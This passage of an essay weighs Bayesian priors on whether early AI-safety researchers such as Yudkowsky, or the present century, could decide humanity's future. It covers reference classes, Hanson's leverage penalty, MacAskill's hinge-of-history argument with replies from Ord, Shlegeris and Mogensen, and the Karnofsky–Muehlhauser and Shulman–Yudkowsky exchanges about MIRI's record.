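One commenter complained that "reference class tennis" filters the evidence, since each side can pick the class that suits it and ignore whatever else it knows. A reader can avoid this by starting with the widest class and using Bayes' rule to update on membership of the narrower one.

The widest reference class is everyone ever born, about 100 billion people. If exactly one of them is the most important person in history, and nothing distinguishes the candidates, each has a prior probability of 10⁻¹¹. Raising that to 1 percent means moving the odds from 1:100 billion to 1:99, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a billion, or about 30 bits, where each bit doubles the odds.

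A participant in the 2010 thread illustrated this amount with a machine that prints only ones if a certain religion is true, and prints ones and zeros at random if it is false. Each additional one doubles the odds that the religion is true. After 30 ones in a row, the odds have grown about a billionfold, so someone who started at one in a billion should now be undecided. Someone who would be convinced well before that point started with a higher probability than they thought.

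Evidence of this strength sounds impossible to get for a living person, but simply belonging to a very small class can supply most of it. Suppose 100 people work on the problem. They are one in a billion of all the people ever born, so an ordinary person has about a one in a billion chance of being among them. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on the probability that the most important person *is* among them. (Here "most important" and "critical to solving the problem" count as the same thing, which is generous to the researchers.)

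| Probability that one of the 100 is the most important person | Likelihood ratio from being one of them | Bits | Resulting probability for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 billion | 29.9 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 million | 26.6 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 19.9 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 6.6 | 1 in a billion |

The second row uses the narrow reference class from the start of this section, in which a person is one of 100 and there is a one in ten chance that somebody's work proves critical. It agrees with the wide class once the evidence is counted. Being one of the 100 supplies nearly 27 of the 30 bits of evidence, and the remaining factor of ten has to come from facts about the individual, such as having founded the field or solved one of its problems.

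Most of the disagreement about the prior therefore concerns the first column, which depends on facts about the world: whether the danger is real, whether research can avert it, and whether the work of the first 100 people will still matter when thousands more have joined them. A critic who gives a typical member of the group a one-in-a-billion chance of being critical has to put the chance that any of them is critical at one in 10 million. Few people who take AI risk at all seriously would put it that low.

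A sceptic still has a good argument for a low figure in the first column. Many small groups believe that they are working on the problem that will decide humanity's future. If there are 1,000 of them with 100 members each, only one group can contain the most important person in history, so the average probability for a group is at most 1 in 1,000, and for a member 1 in 100,000. A reader who knows nothing about AI, except that some people are worried about it, has no reason to begin higher than that. To do so, the reader needs grounds for thinking that this problem is more serious than the other 999, and those have to come from the arguments about AI. (Whether our place in history is a further reason for a low prior is a separate matter.)

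### Whether individual chances add up

The couch exchange arose when an opponent tried to use multifoliaterose's estimate against him. The opponent supposed that Yudkowsky had an ability found in 1 person in 10,000. A billion such researchers would then require a population of 10 trillion, more than a thousand times the number of people alive. multifoliaterose replied that the probability that n similar people can do something isn't n times the probability that one of them can. The opponent answered that even more people would then be needed.

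This would be right if the researchers worked separately. If n people each have an independent probability p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. With a billion people who each have a one in a billion chance, that probability is only about 63 percent. People who cooperate can exceed the np limit. Two people who each have a 1 percent chance of getting the couch downstairs alone might have a 90 percent chance together, because the job needs someone at each end. This fits multifoliaterose's view that MIRI should work with existing institutions instead of working alone.

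The original estimate, however, was of each person's chance of playing a critical role, and those chances do add up to the expected number of critical people. If 1,000 researchers each have a chance of one in a billion, the expected number is one in a million, and the probability that any of them is critical can't be higher than that. The couch example is consistent with this, since if both movers are essential, both are critical, and each one's chance of being critical is as high as the chance that the pair moves the couch. Someone who thinks a community of researchers has a fair chance of solving the problem can't also give all its members a negligible chance of mattering, unless the community is enormous or most of the people who will matter have yet to join.

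### Calibration at extreme probabilities

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, raised a different objection in *On Overconfidence* (2015). He questioned whether anyone can be as sure of anything similar as multifoliaterose's number implies, however multifoliaterose arrived at it. The Global Priorities Project, a research group, had published an online AI risk calculator that didn't let users enter a probability below 0.01 percent for dangerous superintelligence within a century. Some readers complained that they wanted to enter one in a million or less.

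Alexander first appealed to experiments in which people answer true-or-false questions and state how sure they are. By his account, people who claim 99 percent confidence are wrong about 20 percent of the time. Those who put their chance of error at one in 100,000 are wrong 15 percent of the time, and those who put it at one in a million are wrong 5 percent of the time, which is 50,000 times as often as they claim.

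He then described what it would take to justify such confidence. Someone who is right to claim odds of one in a million can make a million statements of the same kind and expect to be wrong about once. At 25 predictions to a page, a book as long as *War and Peace* holds 37,500, so a million would fill about 27 such books. Each prediction would have to be about something as hard to predict as the next century of technology. A claim of one in a billion, like multifoliaterose's, would require almost 27,000 books.

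The experiments are weaker evidence than the thought experiment. They show that people overstate their confidence on quiz questions, where a guess is right half the time, but this doesn't establish the correct probability for a claim about AI or about Yudkowsky. A person could be careless with extreme numbers and still be right that an event is very improbable.

Alexander's point about models is harder to escape. A tiny probability usually comes out of some model of how the world works, and the model may be wrong. If M is the model and A is the claim, then

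P(A) ≥ P(M is wrong) × P(A | M is wrong)

The total can't fall below the product on the right, however small a probability the model gives. His example was a group of investment bankers whose model gave their strategy a 1 in 10¹³⁵ chance of missing its targets in a given year. The strategy missed them the next year, in the financial crisis of 2007. For AI, he imagined a 1 percent chance that genetic engineering produces people far more intelligent than anyone alive and a 1 percent chance that they then build human-level AI within the century. That route alone gives human-level AI a 1 in 10,000 chance, so someone who estimates 1 in a million has in effect ruled out the route, perhaps without having thought of it.

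### Claims that resemble a lottery

Some tiny probabilities are nevertheless correct. Alexander gave the example of a lottery, in which anyone can say that a given ticket has less than a one in a million chance of winning. Filling the 27 books is easy here, because each line can name another ticket holder. He compared this to throwing a dart at a board that is almost entirely red, where even a person with no skill is nearly certain to hit red.

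The limit set by model error also applies to lotteries, but there it doesn't change the estimate much. Even if the draw is rigged, a stranger's ticket is no more likely to win than in a fair draw, so P(A | M is wrong) is as small as the original figure. The limit matters only when some plausible alternative model would make the particular claim much more probable.

One reply to the example of the machine that printed 30 ones is roughly to imagine a trillion variants of the religion, at most one of them true. Someone picks a variant at random, tests it and gets 30 ones in a row. A fluke is still about 1,000 times as likely as having picked the true variant, because the prior is one in a trillion and the likelihood ratio is only about a billion. Thirty bits of evidence are therefore too few to make a claim probable when it singles out one of a trillion equally likely possibilities.

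The lottery comparison also applies to periods of time. The opponent who built the estimate from its parts had said that any probability below 1 percent for human-level AI in the near future would be severely overconfident. Someone replied that this can't be a general rule, because the probabilities of the first such AI arriving in each period of the earth's future can't add up to more than 1. Three million years contain 60,000 periods of 50 years, and at most 100 of them can have a 1 percent or higher chance of being the one in which it arrives. This is true, but people have specific reasons to single out the coming decades, such as the existence of a research field that is trying to build human-level AI, and they have no such reason to single out a period in the distant future.

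A person chosen at random from the 100 billion people in history has a 10⁻¹¹ probability of being the most important of them. The danger from AI is a different kind of claim, because it concerns a few broad possibilities about a technology. Alexander cited a survey in which highly cited AI researchers gave answers that multiply out to a few percent for an existential catastrophe within a century.

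The claim about Yudkowsky lies between the two. It resembles a lottery with somewhere between a hundred and a few million tickets, some worth much more than others, and possibly no prize. In the test with the books, a writer can easily produce a billion true sentences saying that some named person will not play a critical role in Friendly AI, as long as nearly all the names belong to people who have never worked on it. If the names must belong to people who were among the first to work full time on a problem that might be decisive, the writer runs out of names after a few thousand at most. Nobody can check a rate of one in a billion against so few cases, so the number would have to come from a model, and we would have to be nearly certain that the model was right.

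For the broad claim, a prior between one in 1,000 and one in a million is therefore defensible, depending on the probability that early work on the problem matters. One in a billion is too low, given how little anyone knew in 2010 about how AI would develop. The narrow claim is less likely, because a dozen people would have to do everything themselves before any larger and richer project did. But even for that claim, there is reason to hesitate before going as low as 10⁻⁹. If there is one chance in 1,000 that a few people with the right insight could build such an AI, and one in 10,000 that this group would be the one to do it safely, the product is 10⁻⁷.

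## Setting a prior from our place in history

The priors in the last section compared a member of the group with the 100 billion or so people born up to now. If humanity survives and spreads into space, far more people are still to come, and a claim to affect all of them looks correspondingly less likely. Unlike multifoliaterose's low prior about Yudkowsky, this one applies to everybody alive today. It also counts against the cause itself, because if almost nobody can be in a position to decide the fate of so many people, a danger that would put us in that position is improbable too.

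### Hanson's leverage penalty

Yudkowsky came to this prior through a puzzle about a stranger who promises to save an enormous number of lives in return for five dollars. One common way of setting priors halves a hypothesis's probability for each bit of information needed to state it, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. The problem, which he described in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), is that a short description can name an enormous number, so the promised benefit grows much faster than its probability shrinks.

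Robin Hanson suggested lowering a hypothesis's prior in proportion to the number of people someone could affect if it were true. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, called this a leverage penalty. Suppose some people each decide the fate of X others, and nobody's fate depends on more than one such decider. Then at most one person in X can be a decider, and someone who knows nothing about who or where they are should put their chance of being one at no more than 1/X. Yudkowsky allowed for up to ten people sharing each responsibility and up to ten such decisions shaping each life, which raises the limit to 100/X.

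He worried that this could lead people to dismiss ordinary strong evidence. In his example, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. If the equations are correct, our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). We could prevent those people from existing by destroying ourselves first, so we would have influence over all of them. A colleague applies the leverage penalty, gives the equations a prior of about one in a googolplex, and rejects them. More data would not change the colleague's mind, because that would take on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, far more than any brain can take in.

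The difficulty goes away when the stakes are smaller. Yudkowsky supposed, very loosely, that the part of the universe we can reach could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, of which humans on Earth live about 10¹¹. The prior probability of being in our position is then about 10⁻⁶⁸, and overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence. He argued that looking around a room provides enough, because if the world is as it seems, only people on Earth have such experiences. To overcome the penalty, a person's experiences need only be at least as rare as the influence that person claims.

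He then imagined that 10,000 people in all of history make a major contribution to a project that averts extinction. If someone is already among the 10¹¹ humans, the probability that they are also one of these contributors is one in ten million, which adds about 23 bits of improbability. So nearly all of the improbability comes from living on Earth at this stage of history. Someone who dismisses a small group because the future is vast should, by the same reasoning, doubt that they are an early human themselves.

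People can tell from what they see around them that they are among the first 10¹¹ humans, but not whether the first humans decide the fate of the rest. The figure of 10⁻⁶⁸ is the prior probability that both claims are true. Once we know that we are early, whether early people decide the fate of the rest is an ordinary question about the world, and the probability that they do need not be anywhere near 10⁻⁶⁸.

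Yudkowsky's answer also assumes that experiences like ours are rare. If later civilizations run detailed simulations of their ancestors, with perhaps 10²⁰ simulated views of the room for every real one, someone who sees that view can no longer conclude that they are an early human. He thought that this would dilute our probable influence, though it might still be large.

Yudkowsky was not satisfied with the penalty either. If the sky opened and the stranger produced billion-to-one evidence for the claim, someone using the penalty would multiply a practically zero probability by a billion and still consider the claim practically impossible. Yudkowsky said he would instead conclude that his prior had been wrong. He could find no better proposal than a leverage penalty combined with a complexity penalty, but called it "both recent and weak even by my standards".

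### MacAskill's case against the hinge of history

The philosopher William MacAskill posted a related argument online in 2019 and revised it for a book in honour of Derek Parfit, a philosopher who had written that we live during "the hinge of history". *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) distinguishes two views that could support Parfit's claim. On the first, we are passing through a period of unusually high extinction risk that will end once we become wiser or spread to other planets. On the second, which MacAskill associates with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, some technology, most likely AI smarter than people, will soon let whoever controls it fix the values of civilization permanently.

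MacAskill defines the influence of a time as how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. This definition fits his practical question of whether altruists should act now or save. At a real return of 5 percent, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so acting now makes sense only if the opportunities are unusually good. Influence in this sense also depends on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of later history, but had no way of knowing it, was not influential.

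He tests the claim that we are among the very most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. His prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, under which a person should reason as if they were a random member of the population. If n people ever live, the prior probability of being among the m most influential is m/n, just as it is for being among the m funniest. If a billion people live per century for a billion years, the total is 10¹⁶ people. If people also settle 0.1 percent of the stars in the Milky Way at the same density, the total is 10²⁴. The chance of being among the million most influential is then one in 10¹⁸, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only 100 trillion people to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

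People often accept things that were this improbable beforehand. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe the order we see. MacAskill replies that a pack in perfect order would be different, because a plausible alternative explanation is that nobody shuffled it. He thinks it is similarly "fishy" that we seem to live at the decisive moment, and that mistaken reasoning is a better explanation than that we really do. Nearby events are easier to see than distant ones, and people who want more work on extinction have a motive to find the danger large. He cites the minister Li Si, who told the ruler of Qin that he faced "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

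Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. By comparison, a randomized trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a ratio of about 3, and statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. MacAskill doubted that the arguments about AI and other dangers could justify so large an increase, because they were informal, had little data behind them, and had received limited criticism from outsiders.

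The paper gives no final figure. A later forum post reports MacAskill's estimate as 0.1 to 1 percent for the current century, and a calculation in his 2019 version shows how someone could reach the lower end. The calculation starts with a prior of 1 in 100,000, assuming an expected million centuries with the most influential one in the first tenth. If this were the most influential century, evidence that looks decisive would be nearly certain to exist. If it weren't, MacAskill supposed, there would still be a 1 in 100 chance of such evidence, since at least one century in the past 10,000 years must have looked decisive to people living in it. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 100, and the posterior is about 1 in 1,000.

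The suspicion of mistaken reasoning deserves some weight, but it can be taken too far. Yudkowsky had warned in *Pascal's Muggle* that people who place themselves in a large class of the self-deluded, and then dismiss every further argument as more possible delusion, can never find out that they were right. A commenter on MacAskill's argument added that a far-reaching hypothesis has many implications, so a critic can pick whichever sounds least likely. An implausible implication chosen this way is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than one the critic named in advance.

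### Extinction and the length of the future

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, objected to the prior itself. If humanity went extinct in the next century, or its values were permanently locked in, people alive around now would have a decent chance of being the most influential ever. A prior that nearly rules out their being the most influential therefore also nearly rules out extinction and lock-in. Ord thought this conclusion was too strong, since nobody can learn that a catastrophe is nearly impossible just by imagining how many people would live if it didn't happen.

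Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, made a similar complaint with numbers. The 2019 version gave civilization a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years. If every century is equally dangerous, that means an extinction risk of about one in a billion per century. Shlegeris thought it more natural to start from present risks, because we know more about them than about the distant future. If nuclear weapons alone bring a risk of 0.1 percent per century, and that risk stays constant, humanity is unlikely to last much beyond 1,000 centuries.

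MacAskill accepted that he had stated the prior badly. In the corrected version, if civilization will last for n centuries, this century has a 1/n chance of being the most influential. This doesn't imply anything about how large n is. The prior now gives a low probability to the future being vast and us also being among its most influential people, which is compatible with a high risk of extinction this century. Shlegeris agreed that the correction met this particular complaint.

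Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that the correction changes the claim. People who say that we live at the hinge of history usually mean that humanity's survival is in doubt. MacAskill's claim includes the assumption that humanity survives for a very long time, so anyone who knew it to be true would have no reason to work against extinction. Mogensen proposed requiring only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical, but the prior is then no longer tiny.

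Let N be the number of present and future people, in millions. For each possible N, the chance of being among the top million is 1/N. Averaging over the possibilities gives

P(among the top million) = E(1/N)

where E stands for the expected value. It is tempting to use 1/E(N) instead, but the two can be very far apart. A small chance of an enormous future makes E(N) enormous, while a small chance of a short future keeps E(1/N) from being tiny. If there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last, N is 7,700 in that case, and E(1/N) is at least 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. This is more than 10 trillion times MacAskill's one in 10¹⁸.

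One in 77,000 is still low only because the calculation picks out a million of the 7.7 billion people alive, and differences between contemporaries are separate from our place in history. If N counts centuries instead, the same 10 percent risk of extinction gives this century at least a 10 percent chance of being the most influential of those that remain, because no others remain if it is the last. A reader who puts the risk of extinction this century at 0.1 percent gets a floor of only 0.1 percent. The prior therefore depends on how dangerous the reader already thinks the century is, so it isn't an independent reason to think the century is safe.

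### How much being early matters

Shlegeris had a further objection, which the correction did not address. He thought our position seems fishy mostly because we are early, not because early people might be influential. If about a tenth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, then being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people, which we apparently are. Someone who demands extraordinary evidence that this century is the most influential should therefore demand nearly as much evidence that we are this early.

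The arithmetic supports him. Take 10²⁴ people in total, and let s be the share of the million most influential who belong to the first 10¹¹. By Bayes' rule,

P(influential | early) = s × 10⁻¹⁸ / 10⁻¹³ = s / 100,000

Here 10⁻¹⁸ is the prior chance of being among the million most influential people, and 10⁻¹³ is the chance of being early. The total population cancels out, so a future a trillion times larger would give the same answer for the same s. The uniform prior gives such a small result because it implicitly sets s at 10⁻¹³, which assumes that early people are no more likely to be influential than anyone else. If half of the most influential people are early, the answer is 1 in 200,000.

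A commenter illustrated the mistake with a woman checking a lottery ticket, whose phone dies after she has matched seven numbers. She considers giving the prize to a research institute. It would be odd for her to doubt that the gift would do any good because winning *and* doing good with the money was so improbable beforehand. Most of that improbability came from winning, and she now has strong evidence that she has won.

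There are ordinary reasons to expect s to be well above 10⁻¹³. Shlegeris pointed out that a small population on one planet can die out in ways that a civilization scattered across galaxies can't, and that later technology might reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. Early people can also affect later ones, but not vice versa. MacAskill grants some of this. He treats life on a single planet as grounds for a major update, and rapid economic growth as the best argument that our time is unusual. Growth of even 2 percent a year can't last, because after 10,000 years it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. If critical technologies decide the future, people are likely to discover them during a period of fast growth.

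Ord went further and wanted the prior itself to favour early times. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if an event has not happened in n periods, it has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the rule gives a chance of about 1 in 2,000 that the first event to permanently settle humanity's future happens this century. Ord preferred to measure time in human lives. He estimated that about a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the figure to about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent with a variant called the Jeffreys prior.

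MacAskill answered in a long footnote and in the online discussion. He argued that this prior depends heavily on when the count begins, such as the start of industry, of our species or of mammals, and that it would have led people to expect that the most influential time was already past. He added that it fails for other superlatives, since the first person ever born would have to assign a 50 percent chance to being the strongest person who will ever live. If only three people ever lived, their probabilities of being the most influential would add up to three-quarters, but they should add up to one because one of the three must be.

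Ord agreed that the rule does not suit arbitrary superlatives. He meant it for events such as extinction, which can happen only once, and said his main point was only that the prior should decline with time. This resolves the example about strength but not the rule's dependence on a starting date. For that, he suggested adjusting the rule to each kind of event.

Others proposed testing the priors against history. One participant argued that, under the uniform prior, life was extremely unlikely to travel to the Moon within humanity's first million years. Another replied that first occurrences can cluster early even if the greatest ones don't, and that these events would be surprisingly late under Ord's prior.

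### The same evidence with different priors

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of prior. Suppose humanity's history will last a million centuries and exactly one of them is the most influential. A uniform prior gives each century one chance in a million. A prior weighted towards early centuries could give century k a probability of 1/(14.4k), where the 14.4 makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose also that the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of the present century, as in MacAskill's 2019 calculation.

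| Prior | Present century before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Early-weighted, present century is number 2,000 | 0.0035% | 0.35% |
| Early-weighted, counted in blocks of population, present block is number 20 | 0.35% | 26% |
| Early-weighted, count starts today | 6.9% | 88% |

(The third row replaces the million centuries with a million equal blocks of people, using Ord's estimate that the living are a twentieth of everyone so far.)

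Changing the shape of the prior, from the first row to the second, multiplies the result by 35. Changing the unit or the starting point changes the result far more, which supports MacAskill's complaint. The last row compares this century only with later ones. A person deciding what to do should make that comparison, but that alone does not justify starting the count today. Learning that the most influential century was not in the past would raise the probability in the second row only from 0.35 percent to about 0.8 percent.

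Still, a low posterior requires near certainty that all the early-weighted priors are wrong. A reader who gives 90 percent of the weight to the first row and 10 percent to the last ends up at 41 percent. In the discussion, MacAskill strongly agreed that, under a mixture of priors, early people being the most influential is not very unlikely. He called our earliness an enormous update, though smaller than Ord believed, partly because he would count all conscious observers and not only humans, which makes us less early.

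### Whether later people will be better placed

By this point MacAskill's case relies more on comparing the present with the next few centuries than on the size of the future. He argues that people's influence has been rising because their knowledge has grown. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing of most extinction risks and held moral views we now find appalling. Even in 1970, people could do little about risks from AI. If the trend continues, our successors will spend money better than we can, so we should pass it on to them.

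Mogensen objects that this makes ours the most influential time so far, which is unlikely under the self-sampling assumption. He also thinks MacAskill compares the wrong quantities. Someone choosing between spending and investing needs to know which does more good now. If the value of both has risen equally over the centuries, the trend is no reason to prefer investing.

MacAskill concedes that, in deciding how to act, we should compare ourselves with the people to whom we can pass resources, perhaps those of the next 1,000 years. Over that period, the uniform prior is no longer astronomically small. He says early settlement of one planet and fast growth might make the next few centuries special, but do little to single out the present. That is a reasonable objection to arguments from earliness alone. The case for acting on AI now therefore depends on more specific claims, that AI could exceed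 human abilities within decades and that work done beforehand could change the result. If both are true, money invested for 200 years would become available too late to affect that result.

MacAskill says that anyone who finds it hard to believe that we are among the most influential people ever must reject the Bostrom–Yudkowsky account of AI. This goes too far, because someone could accept the account but expect the decisive AI in 300 years, or expect it soon but think that people today understand too little to affect it. Either person could believe that AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky says, and the second would have more reason for alarm than Yudkowsky does.

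## Weighing a thin record of technical results

Once a reader has a prior, the next thing to weigh is MIRI's short list of technical results. A missing result counts against a group only as far as a good group would have produced it by now. Call a group strong if it can make real progress on its problem, and weak if it can't. If a strong group would have a recognized result by this stage with probability s, and a weak group with probability w, then finding no result has a likelihood ratio of

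(1 − s) / (1 − w)

The table applies this to two cases, for a reader who starts out 20 percent confident that the group is strong. The figures in the table and in this section's other worked examples are invented.

| Case | s | w | Ratio if there is no result | Confidence if there is no result | Confidence if there is a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young field without agreed problems, after a few years | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 19% | 71% |
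| Funded team, after ten years | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 5% | 67% |

In the young field, hardly anybody has a result yet, so the lack of one tells the reader almost nothing. After ten years with money and staff, the same lack is serious evidence. Most of the arguments about MIRI's record have been about which row it belonged in, and a reader can't settle that by counting papers. (These ratios apply to the group, and credence in the cause usually moves much less.)

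### Karnofsky's critique and the institute's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, published the most thorough early assessment in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He had read a very large share of the institute's public writing. Much of his post attacked the institute's arguments, especially its assumption that an advanced AI would be an agent pursuing its own goals. He thought AI could instead work as a tool, like Google Maps, which ranks routes and lets the driver choose. The rest of the post asked whether the institute was the kind of organization a donor should support.

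Karnofsky found that the institute had few accomplishments. In an interview with the institute the year before, GiveWell had described an impressive achievement as something that many have tried and few have managed, and had seen little of that kind. Karnofsky added that the institute published little per person and that its staff seemed to spend most of their time on forum posts, rationality training and popular books. He had not seen it commit to goals that others could measure it against.

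The institute also lacked endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and to Ray Kurzweil, but he found no public statement by either man agreeing with the institute's specific views. He thought that claims with such enormous implications should have won more impressive backing if the institute had argued them well.

Both complaints depend on a high value of s, and Karnofsky gave reasons to think it is high. The institute hoped to develop AI and a theory of how to make it friendly before anyone else developed AI. Its staff and supporters also seemed to believe that they were unusually rational. People with such abilities should have achieved something notable, such as a successful company, a prestigious award or a clear innovation. The lack of such successes would count less against a group that claimed less for itself.

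Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the institute's executive director, agreed with many of the complaints about its past competence when he read a draft. Karnofsky counted this as a significant point in its favour. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser then argued, in effect, that s had been low:

- As far as he knew, the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements.
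- It had put building a movement before research, because a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and until very recently it had neither.
- Commercial inventions would mostly have distracted it from its mission.
- Forecasts about the next 30 years can't give anyone quick feedback.

He also observed that the leading AI textbook discussed Friendly AI and the work of researchers associated with the institute.

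The second point is the most important. If the institute had barely begun its research, its publication record could not show much about its research ability, and it belonged in the first row of the table despite its age. But a group that has not tried to do research has also given nobody a reason to raise their estimate of its ability, so a sceptical reader keeps the prior. And once the institute had money and mathematicians, a reader could fairly expect results.

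Karnofsky also cited a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when the annual budget was $541,080. Muehlhauser answered that the institute had won court judgments against two former employees and now had better financial controls. After reading Muehlhauser's list of recent fixes, one commenter asked whether people who had overlooked the standard advice on running a charity might also have overlooked the basics of AI. Another commenter had seen Wikimedia and a music association take years to make the same obvious improvements. If good organizations often start out badly managed, bad management has a likelihood ratio not far below 1, and it is even weaker evidence about the quality of an organization's mathematics.

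### What would have persuaded Shulman

A year later, in the LessWrong post *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013), Peter Hurford asked where such an estimate came from and what counted as success. Yudkowsky answered that success most obviously meant building a Friendly AI, though he would also be content if later history showed that MIRI had mattered. His estimate rested mainly on the observation that nobody else appeared to be doing the work, because he thought it was hard to add much to an effort that many people had already joined. He saw no reason to expect slow progress on a problem merely because it was important.

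A participant called Furcas replied that progress was not the same as success, since MIRI was racing people working on the easier problem of building any AI at all. Furcas still thought that if the future turned out well, there was a better than 10 percent chance, and perhaps a 50 percent chance, that MIRI would have been valuable.

Shulman, by then a research fellow at MIRI, thought this much too high. Many of his reasons were about the world rather than MIRI's talent. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in under 50 years, then a few hundred AIs of roughly human ability, running 1,200 times as fast, should be able to do it in less than a month. He also expected the wider AI community to take up the problem as the technology came visibly closer. A reader who accepts these points will give MIRI a small chance of making the difference, however brilliant its staff are. Shulman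 still thought MIRI had reduced existential risk, and he was glad it existed.

Shulman also described specific evidence of ability that would change his mind. One example was a small MIRI team producing two advances in AI as big as Judea Pearl's causal networks, which are diagrams that let a computer reason about cause and effect. If experts such as Google's Peter Norvig agreed that the advances were important, Shulman would stop complaining and take them as powerful support for the view that MIRI could be more productive than the rest of the AI field. He still would not be confident that MIRI could build a Friendly AI, because he thought the plan required more major discoveries than anyone in history had made.

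Yudkowsky objected that MIRI should not publish advances like those, and that progress on making AI friendly would probably excite AI researchers less than equally difficult work on making it powerful. He asked Shulman for the *least* impressive thing he could do that Shulman's view ruled out. A sceptic who calls something nearly impossible has to change their mind a good deal if it happens. His examples of successes that few people would have predicted included writing a hugely popular Harry Potter story and using it to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

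Shulman answered that these successes were not very surprising, given what he already knew of Yudkowsky's verbal ability and initiative. Wei Dai, another participant, said that after someone does something apparently impossible, he generally expects further successes of about the same difficulty in related fields, but still considers success at something much harder improbable.

Yudkowsky was right to ask for a smaller test than two Pearl-sized advances within a few years. Suppose a group with a real chance of reaching MIRI's goal would pass that test with probability 0.05, and an ordinary group with probability 0.0001. Passing would multiply the odds that MIRI is the first kind of group by 500, but failing would multiply them by 0.95, so failure would be very weak evidence against MIRI. Shulman offered a test that MIRI could plausibly pass or fail, in which independent AI experts would judge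 the output of its research workshops without knowing who had produced it. If a strong group would do much better than its competitors with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.2, a win would multiply the odds by 3.5 and a loss by about 0.4.

Yudkowsky thought academics were terrible judges of anything that did not come with overwhelming evidence. By his account, they would have rejected several ideas he considered correct, including the feasibility of molecular nanotechnology. This argument has some force, but it implies a lower s, so MIRI's lack of visible results counts less against it only because its successes would also be hard to see. Suppose the strong and weak teams in the second row of the table each publish only half of their results, and outsiders recognize only half of those. The chance of a visible result is then 0.2 for the strong team and 0.025 for the weak one.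 If a reader sees no results, their confidence that the team is strong falls from 20 percent to 17 percent, instead of to 5 percent. A strong team therefore loses less credibility when it shows no results, but outsiders have little chance of finding out that it is strong.

He also declined to estimate MIRI's chances because he said he didn't know how to put a probability on something that looks impossible until someone does it. In his experience, plans changed, unexpected help and obstacles appeared, and the people who made progress were those who had attacked the hardest part of the problem directly. He therefore asked whether any other course of action attacked that part better, or avoided relying on someone else to perform a miracle.

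This may be a good rule for a researcher who has already chosen a problem. Shulman replied that MIRI was asking for other people's money and time, and that those people had alternatives, such as a fund that invests money for later use, or work on engineered pandemics. They needed some estimate, or else extraordinary evidence for trusting Yudkowsky's judgment over everyone else's. Wei Dai worried that Yudkowsky was justifying his plans with a theory of knowledge that he had invented and few others had examined. Dai also thought the work could do harm by speeding up AI, in which case a small chance of success was not enough to recommend it.

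Shulman and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement when Shulman listed real donors and the options they were considering. Yudkowsky said this was a different sort of discussion, and asked his critics always to name the alternative at stake in the debate. A donor can compare MIRI with an investment fund without knowing either one's exact chance of success, but judging their "relative plausibility", as Yudkowsky called it, still means judging probabilities.

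### How Karnofsky came to accept the cause

Karnofsky had never treated his doubts about the institute as a reason to dismiss the danger. In an early post, GiveWell had called the risks from AI enormous and worthy of serious discussion, while advising that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In his 2012 critique, he called reducing the risk of global catastrophe a promising cause. But he doubted the institute's specific account of the danger, in large part because it lacked expert support.

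He explained his reasoning in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), which he wrote while running Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. In 2012 he had assumed that every important topic has a community of experts. He thought that if the experts on AI did not endorse MIRI's arguments, they probably had strong objections they weren't bothering to publish, and he guessed that these concerned the difference between tools and agents.

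From 2013 Karnofsky lived in San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message Karnofsky considered very similar to MIRI's, though more carefully stated. He expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule the book, but it got a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving AI the right values was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that AI researchers had no hidden objections.

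Karnofsky (2016) concluded in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that no academic field could be considered "the locus of relevant expertise" on the subject. The question mixed technical and social matters and didn't belong to any particular branch of computer science.

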